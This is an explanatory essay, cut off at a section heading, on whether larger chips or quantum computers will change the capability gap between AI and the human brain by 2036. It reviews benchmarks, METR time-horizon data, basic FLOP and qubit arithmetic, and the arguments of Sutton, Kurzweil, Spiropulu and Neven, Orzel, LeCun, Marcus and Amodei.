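# Quantum computing, larger chips and the gap between AI and the human brain to 2036

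## The gap between AI and the human brain, and the hardware that might change it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do what people do by thinking, such as reading, reasoning, planning and recognising what a camera records. Nearly every leading AI system of 2026 is a neural network, a very large formula whose numerical settings a computer adjusts by working through examples. The idea goes back to the 1940s, when researchers modelled nerve cells as simple switches, and people have compared AI with the human brain ever since. Those who make the comparison often say that AI is still at an early stage and that better hardware will decide how it measures up to the brain. They usually have in mind either a quantum computer, which calculates with the quantum states of atoms, light or electrical circuits, or a larger version of the chips that AI runs on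 today.

The period at issue runs from December 2026 to the end of 2036. Quantum computers and larger chips appear together in the forecast but have little else in common. Ordinary chips come from a mature industry and already run practically all AI, while quantum computers are still experimental and play almost no part in it. Evidence about one is a poor guide to the other, so they need to be assessed separately.

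### Why the gap is not one number

AI and the brain can be compared on power use, computing speed and the amount of data they need to learn. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large data centre draws millions of times that. Estimates of how many operations the brain performs each second differ by several powers of ten. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the language used to train a chatbot. These gaps can grow or shrink without any change in what a machine can do.

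Most people use "the gap" to mean the capability gap, the difference between what AI systems and people can do on each task. AI is ahead on some tasks and people are ahead on others. Pocket calculators surpassed people at arithmetic half a century ago but haven't gained on them in anything else. AI systems in 2026 are uneven in the same way on a far larger scale, so an average over all tasks would hide most of what matters about the gap.

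Even AI models are hard to compare with one another on a single score. In the last week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 eighth on Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous answers, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology outlet. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon to lead with 65 points, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. Arena measures which answers users prefer, which is only loosely related to what a model can do.

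### People and AI systems at the end of 2026

AI is now better at mathematics than nearly everyone. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks of points and lines. Open problems have no published answer for a model to repeat.

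The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a far more famous problem and had gone unsolved for more than 160 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct, after several independent checking programs had passed it.

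The machine's share of this work is less clear. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims. On this evidence, a person and an AI system together did what people alone had not managed, and the AI supplied steps that its human partner could not have.

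The lead in mathematics and programming exists partly because a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training program strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well where scoring is automatic and badly where success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a research direction, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, drawing on MIT Technology Review.

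Some results depend heavily on how the tester connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. It is the third in a series that the ARC Prize foundation makes harder as models improve. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra, a later model than GPT-5.6 Sol.

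The difference lay in the harness, the program that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it grows long. At medium effort, the model scored 38.6% with the Standard harness and 98.4% with the Provider Adapter, which cost less than half as much to run. OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished all six levels of a game when its reasoning was retained. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

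Choosing which score to compare with the human 100% is partly a matter of judgment. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so its 62.7% is the better number for ranking models. But human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and a harness that discards the model's reasoning removes that memory, so 99.9% seems the fairer figure for comparison with people. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. These results do not make Astra equal to a person in general. ARC Prize reserves the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and puzzle games test a small part of that. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economic work, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no score for Astra on GDPval, its own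 test of professional tasks.

Long stretches of unsupervised work are harder to measure. The best-known attempt comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, its staff first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, and then fit a curve for each model that relates the chance of success to that length. In simplified form the curve is

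P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. At t = h the chance is exactly one half. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. It is no promise that the model can work for two hours without a mistake, and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is a good deal shorter.

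*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

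The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Those times are often guesses. In its January 2026 revision of the measure, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

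Records of everyday work suggest much shorter task lengths. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's agents therefore succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly two hours, compared with about forty hours on METR's chart, if the work-week figure there refers to the usual 50% standard. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

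The technology writer Ramez Naam gives a harsher estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's chart had put Claude Mythos Preview, a model of early 2026, at four hours by the same standard. Part of the discrepancy arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist doing familiar work may be as much as ten times faster. The mix of tasks also matters, since researchers may assign harder work as the agents improve. Even with generous allowance for both, Naam has a case that benchmark time horizons overstate how long an AI system can work unattended in a real office.

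People still lead AI most clearly in work that calls for judgment. In one task in METR's update, AI had to design new tests for AI models, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's researchers said that they still choose promising directions better than AI does, and that the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people, according to the Russian outlet iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The researchers are not neutral judges of their own importance, though one of them doubted that the advantage would last. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but misses what the user wanted.

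People also learn on the job, so an employee is usually more useful after six months than on the first day. A model's internal settings don't change in ordinary use, so it can keep what it learns during an assignment only in notes or in the text it is currently processing. The swing in the ARC-AGI-3 scores came from this kind of memory, over the length of a single game. The handicap is presumably larger over months of work, but none of the tests above measures it.

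The evidence on physical skill is thinner. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate, but without a human error rate for the same line, it is unclear whether the system sorts better than a person. The human advantage is more in the range of tasks a person can do. The worker at that station can also clear a jam, carry a box upstairs and cook dinner without an engineer preparing each task.

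### What a neural network computes

Most of the computing in each of these systems, from the theorem prover to the robot, is the same kind of arithmetic. Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple rule such as "replace anything negative with zero".

For example, a layer might have two inputs, 3 and 1, and two outputs. The weights are 1 and 2 for the first output, and 1 and −4 for the second. The first sum is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. The second is 1×3 − 4×1 = −1, which the rule turns into 0. The layer passes on the list (5, 0). Mathematicians call the table of weights a matrix and the operation matrix multiplication. Real layers follow the same procedure with many thousands of inputs and outputs.

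A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one such arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The small layer above took four multiplications and two additions, or 6 FLOP. A large layer takes about two FLOP per weight, one multiplication and one addition. FLOP measure the size of a job, while FLOP/s is the speed of the machine doing it, in operations per second.

A language model turns text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through the model's layers, and the result is a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If a model has N weights and uses all of them, each token takes about 2N FLOP, or about 200 billion FLOP for a model with 100 billion weights. This is inference compute, the compute used to run a model that has already been trained.

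Training runs the same calculation and then goes backwards. The network predicts the next token of a text that people have already written, and the training program measures how far off the prediction was. It then works back through the layers to find out how much each weight contributed to the error, and nudges every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − (step size) × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

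For each layer, the backward pass takes two matrix multiplications of the same size as the forward one, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to compute the correction to the weights. The two passes together take about 6N FLOP per token, so a training run over D tokens takes about 6 × N × D. With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 190 years. Ten thousand such chips would finish in a week if none were ever idle.

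The work can be divided this way because the entries of a matrix product do not depend on one another. Thousands of arithmetic units can each calculate a few entries at the same time. AI chips are mostly large arrays of these units, with memory alongside to supply them with data.

### Three meanings of "larger chips"

The phrase "larger chips" covers three developments. One is to give each chip more silicon area while using the same kind of circuits. Doubling the area roughly doubles the number of arithmetic units and the power draw, and it saves some of the time and energy needed to move data between separate chips.

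They can also make transistors, the tiny switches that make up a circuit, smaller, so that more fit into each square millimetre and the chip can stay the same size. Smaller transistors have usually also needed less energy per operation, a benefit that enlarging the chip does not bring. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, mostly refers to growth from shrinking transistors.

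Finally, a data-centre operator can connect more chips of the same design. Cost and power use then rise at least in proportion to the number of chips, and the connections must carry partial results fast enough to keep the chips busy. News reports about "bigger" AI hardware often fail to distinguish between the three approaches, although physics limits the size and density of a chip, while money and electricity limit the size of a cluster. All three approaches let the machine do more of the same matrix multiplications per second, so existing AI software can use it with fairly modest changes.

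### What a quantum computer does differently

A quantum computer's unit of information is the qubit, a physical system with two distinguishable states, which physicists write as |0⟩ and |1⟩. An ordinary bit is always in one state or the other, but a qubit can also be in a superposition of the two, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the numbers a and b are called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit ends the superposition. The result is 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and the qubit is left in the state that was measured.

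Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Ten qubits have 1,024, and each additional qubit doubles the number. This growth led to the popular but mistaken idea that a quantum computer tries all answers at once and reads off the right one, and two qubits are enough to show why it is wrong.

Suppose that one of the four strings is the answer to some problem, say 10, and that the computer has a circuit that recognises it. The program first puts the qubits into an equal superposition:

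½|00⟩ + ½|01⟩ + ½|10⟩ + ½|11⟩

It then runs the recognising circuit once. The circuit acts on the whole superposition and marks the answer by reversing the sign of its amplitude:

½|00⟩ + ½|01⟩ − ½|10⟩ + ½|11⟩

In a sense the machine has now checked all four strings, but measuring it at this point would only return one of them at random. The probability of each string is the square of its amplitude, and (−½)² and (½)² are both ¼.

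The calculation works because amplitudes interfere. They can be negative, so they can cancel or reinforce one another in a way that probabilities cannot. The program applies one more operation, which replaces each amplitude with twice the average of all four minus that amplitude. The average is (½ + ½ − ½ + ½)/4 = ¼, and twice that is ½. Each of the three wrong strings therefore gets ½ − ½ = 0, and 10 gets ½ + ½ = 1. A measurement now returns 10 with certainty. The program has used the recognising circuit once, while a person who checks the strings one by one needs 2.25 looks on average.

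This is the smallest case of a search method that Lov Grover published in 1996. With more strings, one round of interference is not enough, and the number of rounds grows as the square root of the number of strings. To search a million possibilities, a quantum computer needs about 785 rounds, while an ordinary computer needs half a million checks on average. This is much faster, but it is not the same as trying every string at once. Researchers have proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better when the only information available is whether each string is right or wrong. Larger quantum speedups exist only for problems whose structure lets interference cancel wrong answers more efficiently. The number of amplitudes does not guarantee that a neural network's matrix multiplications have such a structure.

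Interference requires the amplitudes to stay accurate, but in real devices stray heat, electrical noise and imprecise control make them drift. With an average of one error per thousand operations, a calculation of a thousand operations finishes without error a little more than a third of the time, and one of ten thousand does so about once in 22,000 attempts. Useful algorithms may need millions or billions of operations.

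Engineers therefore distinguish physical qubits, which are individual pieces of error-prone hardware, from logical qubits, which are more reliable units that error correction builds from many physical ones. With ordinary data, if a sender repeats each bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, an error rate of 1% per copy falls to about 0.03% per bit. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied, so quantum error correction spreads the state across a group of qubits and repeatedly checks whether they still agree, without measuring the state itself. Extra physical qubits help only if their error rate is below a certain threshold; above it, they add more errors than they remove. One logical qubit may take hundreds of physical ones or more, depending on the hardware and the code. Headlines about a thousand-qubit machine usually refer to physical qubits. Such a machine may have only a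 handful of logical qubits or none, although laboratories have begun to demonstrate error correction.

### What would count as hardware changing the gap

New hardware will have changed the capability gap if, at the end of 2036, AI systems can do something they could not have done by then without it. A record in FLOP/s or qubits is not enough by itself, and neither is an earlier arrival. If larger chips bring a capability in 2030 that better methods would have brought in 2034, the chips matter a great deal for those four years but do not affect the gap at the end of 2036. Reducing the money or computing time a task needs counts only if that need was the obstacle, as with a calculation that would otherwise take centuries. Hardware may extend a lead that AI already has as easily as it may close a human one.

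The comparison also needs a baseline, and the natural one differs between the two kinds of hardware. For larger chips, it is a world in which chips and clusters stay as they are at the end of 2026 while researchers keep improving methods and data. For quantum computers, it is a world without useful quantum computers in which ordinary chips keep getting faster every year, which makes this baseline harder to beat.

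Some recent gains clearly fail the test. Two changes of settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, with no new chip or training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI itself, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarises.

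Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who say faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Even if the finding is correct, it concerns a change in the pace of progress and doesn't show how much progress would have happened if hardware had stayed the same.

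AI assistance with research also depends on hardware. Every agent that helps a researcher uses inference compute, and at list prices the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October 2026, up 62% from September. When OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing. We can only estimate how much of the progress to 2036 to credit to better hardware, because we can't observe what would happen if researchers had only 2026 chips until then.

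## Four views of what better hardware will do

People who forecast how AI will compare with the brain disagree about what holds AI back. Some think it needs more conventional computing power, and some think it needs quantum computing. Others say it lacks something other than hardware. Still others expect software, increasingly written by AI itself, to close the gap on chips much like those of 2026. Several of the people below hold parts of more than one view.

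### More and larger ordinary chips

The best-known case for ordinary computing is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use computing power have proved the most effective in the end, "by a large margin".

He argues that the cost of a calculation has fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computers they have now. If computing power were fixed, the main way to improve a program would be to build in human knowledge, and this does help for a while. But over a period not much longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and a simpler program that can use it performs better.

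His first example is chess. The machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of possible continuations. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had spent their careers encoding how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with a program that also learned to judge positions by playing against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later did better with even less human knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes.

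Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building their own ideas about thinking into machines and rely on search and learning, the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely as computing grows. If judgment and learning on the job turn out to be like chess and speech recognition, the remaining human lead will disappear in the same way. Sutton gives no date for this, and he does not claim that hardware is enough by itself, since the extra computing has to go into a method that can use it.

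The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who now works at Google, turned the falling price of computing into a timetable. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimates the computing done by one brain as follows:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023. An error in the estimate does not worry him much, because exponential growth soon makes up for it. In his more recent work, he estimates that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, if the brain does a thousand times more computing than he thinks, machines would need ten more doublings, or about thirteen years, to match it. That delay matters much more to a forecast that ends in 2036 than to one for the whole century.

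Kurzweil also has a model of why the growth should continue. Let V be the computing power that a given sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows faster when computers are better, because engineers use them to design the next generation:

V = C₁ × W

rate of growth of W = C₂ × V

Together these make V grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to V itself. If spending on computing also rises exponentially, the growth rate increases too. Any single technology eventually levels off, and in 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. But transistors had replaced vacuum tubes, which had replaced electrical relays, so he expected another technology to replace flat silicon chips. His candidates included three-dimensional chips, optical computing and quantum computing, but his forecast of cheaper computing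 doesn't depend on any particular one.

The history of neural networks is Kurzweil's strongest evidence. His 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer* describes a visit in 1964 to Frank Rosenblatt, who had built a single-layer network that could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt thought more layers would solve the problem, but died before he could test the idea. In Kurzweil's account, the idea was right, but networks with many layers needed more computing than researchers could afford until the mid-2010s. Between 1969 and 2016, the amount of computing a dollar could buy rose by a factor of about 2.8 billion, after inflation.

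In la Repubblica's *Today everyone talks about AI* (2024), Kurzweil says he forecast human-level AI for 2029 by extending the same price curve. He says a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and buys 500 billion on Nvidia's B200 chip. He still held to that forecast in September 2026, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

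Kurzweil made a similar calculation for humanity as a whole in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his argument as assuming that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and that the world will spend at least $10¹² a year on computing. That spending would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second of capacity every year, which is about his estimate for all living human brains combined.

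Even so, Kurzweil has never said that hardware alone will produce intelligence. In 2001 he called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and his 2005 book describes the software as "even more critical", as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes. He then expected to get the software by scanning brains and copying their design. His later book credits networks that learn from data much more, once computing is cheap enough.

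Heads of AI companies argue from scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of data and computing used to train it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his essay *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If this is literally true, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so steady progress requires spending to multiply. Altman saw no reason for this growth in spending to stop soon, because he expected the economic value of each further step to rise much faster than intelligence.

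### Quantum computing and abilities that ordinary machines lack

Spiropulu and Neven (2026) argue in detail that AI and quantum computing will merge. Their essay, *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, appeared in *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Both writers have a professional stake in the technology. Maria Spiropulu, a particle physicist at the California Institute of Technology, co-founded a company that develops quantum networks. Hartmut Neven is a vice president of engineering at Google, where he founded the Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab in 2012 and still leads it.

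Spiropulu and Neven hold that AI with access to a quantum computer will be able to do things that AI on ordinary hardware never can. Their simplest example is factoring, which means finding the smaller numbers that multiply to give a large one. In about fifty years of trying, nobody has found an efficient way to do this on ordinary computers. Spiropulu and Neven take this as evidence that AI on ordinary chips will not factor large numbers efficiently either, since the compute needed for training and inference would grow exponentially with the length of the number. They estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number, which has about 617 decimal digits, would take an ordinary supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer hours.

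Optimisation, the search for the best of a vast number of combinations, matters more to everyday AI. According to the essay, a quantum computer can solve many kinds of optimisation problem equally well in about the square root of the number of steps a conventional computer needs, and a few kinds in exponentially fewer. An AI system that can use such a machine is therefore more useful than an otherwise identical one that can't. Spiropulu and Neven count at least seventy known quantum algorithms whose advantage grows with problem size, and expect researchers to find many more.

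AI can learn from examples instead of calculating everything from scratch, and the essay accepts that good examples let ordinary computers solve problems they could not solve by calculation alone. But data makes quantum computers more powerful too, and the essay predicts that some problems will remain out of reach for ordinary computers even with data. For many of these problems, good examples are also hard to obtain. Molecules and materials obey quantum physics, and the effort of simulating them accurately on an ordinary computer usually grows exponentially. A quantum computer could run the simulation and supply the results as training data for ordinary AI.

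The most general part of the argument is that the laws of physics determine which operations a computer can perform, because information always takes the form of some arrangement of matter. Quantum operations include everything an ordinary computer can do and more. Spiropulu and Neven infer that the most advanced AI will eventually use them, just as earlier AI took advantage of each improvement in ordinary hardware. They cite Sutton's essay for that history. They also suggest that quantum machines may one day reduce the cost of training neural networks and, more speculatively, that only quantum AI could expand human consciousness.

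The authors acknowledge several weaknesses. Theorists have not fully proved that ordinary computers cannot efficiently solve the problems that quantum computers can. A quantum computer can take in and give out only a small amount of data compared with what its state can represent, a drawback for machine learning, which depends on huge data sets. Researchers have proposed quantum versions of most machine-learning methods, but the authors write "We don't know yet" about whether the theoretical advantages of these versions matter in practice. They note that people find out what works in machine learning mainly by trial and error, and that the trials will have to wait for larger quantum computers.

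Their forecast is also less immediate than their title suggests. They predict that the merger will have happened by the time AI is a hundred years old, which means by about 2050 if AI began around 1950. They could be right even if quantum computers do nothing for AI before 2036. Most of the abilities they describe, such as factoring huge numbers or simulating molecules, are ones that people don't have either, so gaining them would do more to extend AI's lead over people than to close the gap where people are ahead.

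A stronger version of this view holds that AI can't match people without quantum computing. In AI Time Journal's *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Quantum Computing* (2022), Ryan Welsh, chief executive of the AI company Kyndi, says that artificial general intelligence requires it. He argues that such a system would have to query a vast structure of knowledge, and that an ordinary computer would take thousands of years to answer. He was speaking before ChatGPT's release, and he offers no calculation. Spiropulu and Neven's argument doesn't depend on this claim.

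### Hardware is not what is missing

Two quite different arguments lead to this conclusion. One is about quantum computers only, while the other applies to every kind of hardware.

In *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, the physicist Chad Orzel (2025) responds to people who had read about a Google quantum-computing result and asked him whether AI needs quantum computers to work. He says that he cannot judge the Google result, but that the question is based on a misunderstanding of what quantum computers are for.

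A quantum computer speeds up a calculation only if the problem has a suitable structure. It therefore won't necessarily speed up AI, though people assume it will because they hear that quantum computers are extremely fast and that AI needs a great deal of computing. Orzel thinks the suitable problems generally concern a collective property of many things at once, as in factoring or predicting the behaviour of a large group of interacting quantum particles. For most other problems, a quantum computer has to go through the same steps as an ordinary computer, and it performs each of them far more slowly. Orzel says it could in principle run a phone game, but this would be impractical.

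Orzel sees no clear sign that AI has the right structure for quantum computing. Language models are slow and expensive because they do a vast number of ordinary calculations on a vast amount of data. Neural networks and quantum mechanics both rely on linear algebra, the mathematics of lists and tables of numbers. Orzel allows that this may be worth exploring, but the resemblance doesn't show that a quantum computer would need fewer steps. Even if it did need fewer steps, it would require many more and better qubits than existed in 2025. He advises people to stop listening to anyone who calls quantum computing the key to AI.

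None of this is an argument against larger ordinary chips. Orzel assumes that fast graphics processors are the right hardware for the AI of his day, though he doubts that it should be called intelligent.

The broader argument is that present systems learn in the wrong way, so that faster hardware will mostly give more of the same. One of its leading advocates is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and has since left Meta to found a company that pursues a different approach. LeCun points out that language models learn by predicting text, while people and animals learn most of what they know about the physical world by watching it and acting in it. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the eyes have sent the brain about 2 megabytes per second:

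16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

This is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. The child has learned from it how objects fall, break and block one another from view, much of which nobody writes down.

In talks since 2023, LeCun has also objected to the way language models produce answers one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers from a mistake, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still on course is

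P = (1 − e)ⁿ

A long enough answer would then almost certainly fail, as would a long enough quantum calculation without error correction. The conclusion depends on mistakes being independent and permanent. LeCun's alternative, set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is a system with a world model. It would predict the consequences of possible actions in outline and use the predictions to plan.

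The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. He compared scaling laws to Moore's law, since both are patterns observed for a time rather than laws of nature that must continue to hold. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules like those in algebra and ordinary computer programs, while LeCun wants the machine to learn its own picture of the world. Both think the design has to change before more computing can close the gap.

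Sutton partly agrees with them. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he criticised language models for imitating what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He still believes in methods that improve with more computing power, but he doubts that language models are the best example.

### Software that AI helps to write

People who hold the last view accept that AI needs better methods and expect AI to find many of them. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) with three colleagues.

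Their case rests on algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same performance with less computing through better methods or data. A training method that halves the computing a model needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and a company can adopt it without building a factory. Researchers find such methods largely by writing code and running experiments, and AI is already good at programming. Once AI does a large share of this work, each better model speeds up the search for the next one. Software can then improve a great deal before a new kind of hardware gets from the laboratory to mass production.

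The ability to copy a trained model adds to the effect. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of one model each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He expected the clusters of about 2027, which would use the same kind of chips as before, to be large enough for this. Each human expert takes decades to train, but a model trained once can be run in as many copies as the available chips allow.

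*AI 2027* describes the process in stages. AI first takes over the programming in an AI laboratory, then takes over choosing and designing experiments, and finally surpasses the best human researchers. To estimate how long a stage lasts, the forecasters estimate how long people would take to complete it by improving software alone, then divide that time by how much AI speeds up the work. A stage that would take people ten years takes one year if AI makes research ten times as fast.

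The process accelerates only if new ideas do not become too hard to find. Suppose software doubles in efficiency, so the same chips can do twice as much research. If the next doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. If it needs three times as much, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down even though AI is doing the work. Experiments also need computing power, so a shortage of chips could hold back even very many AI researchers.

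Amodei expects limits outside the laboratory too. Cells take time to grow, clinical trials need patients, and some questions cannot be answered without data that nobody has collected. He thinks intelligence helps with all of these limits but cannot remove them.

This view is close to the case for larger chips, and some people hold both. Amodei helped establish scaling laws for language models in 2020, and Anthropic buys chips on an enormous scale. The New Republic's *The Prophet* reports that Kurzweil also came to expect machine-learning systems to improve themselves by designing more powerful neural networks. The two views differ on which input matters most between now and 2036. If METR is right that Anthropic's recent acceleration came mostly from AI's help, that supports the case for software.

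### The questions that divide them

Most of the disagreement is about five questions. The table gives the main answers to each and the view each answer favours. In the last column, "a new way of learning" means the position of LeCun and Marcus.

| Question | Possible answer | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing does the brain do? | Far more than the machines of 2026 | Larger chips |
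| | No more than those machines | A new way of learning, or AI-written software |
| | It depends on quantum effects that ordinary chips cannot reproduce | Quantum computing |
| What does more computing buy? | Steady gains, including on tasks where people still lead | Larger chips |
| | Gains that fade, or that stay within tasks with checkable answers | A new way of learning |
| | Less than better methods do on the same chips | AI-written software |
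| How much can chips and clusters grow by 2036? | Many times over, at a price companies will pay | Larger chips |
| | Only a little | AI-written software, or quantum computing if it is ready |
| How useful are quantum computers for AI? | They solve important problems that AI on ordinary chips cannot | Quantum computing |
| | They speed up very few of the calculations AI needs | Orzel's argument, and any view that does without them |
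| What arrives first? | Much larger clusters, before AI can automate research | Larger chips |
| | AI that automates most AI research | AI-written software |
| | Quantum computers that are useful for AI, before 2036 | Quantum computing |
| | None of these closes the human lead by 2036 | A new way of learning |

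## How much computing the brain does, and whether machines already match it

People are still ahead of AI at some tasks. Larger chips may be what AI lacks if the brain does far more computing than the machines of 2026, but if it does no more than they do, something else must explain the gap. Nerve cells don't do arithmetic, so researchers can't measure the brain's computing directly. They instead estimate how many FLOP/s an ordinary computer would need to do the brain's work.

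*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most thorough attempt to estimate how much computing the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. Dario Amodei, then one of the grant-maker's technical advisers, suggested some of the arguments.

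Carlsmith estimates how much computing would be enough to match the human brain, which may be well above the minimum needed. He compares this to planning a bridge when the only one you know of contains 100,000 bricks. That many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Four ways to estimate it

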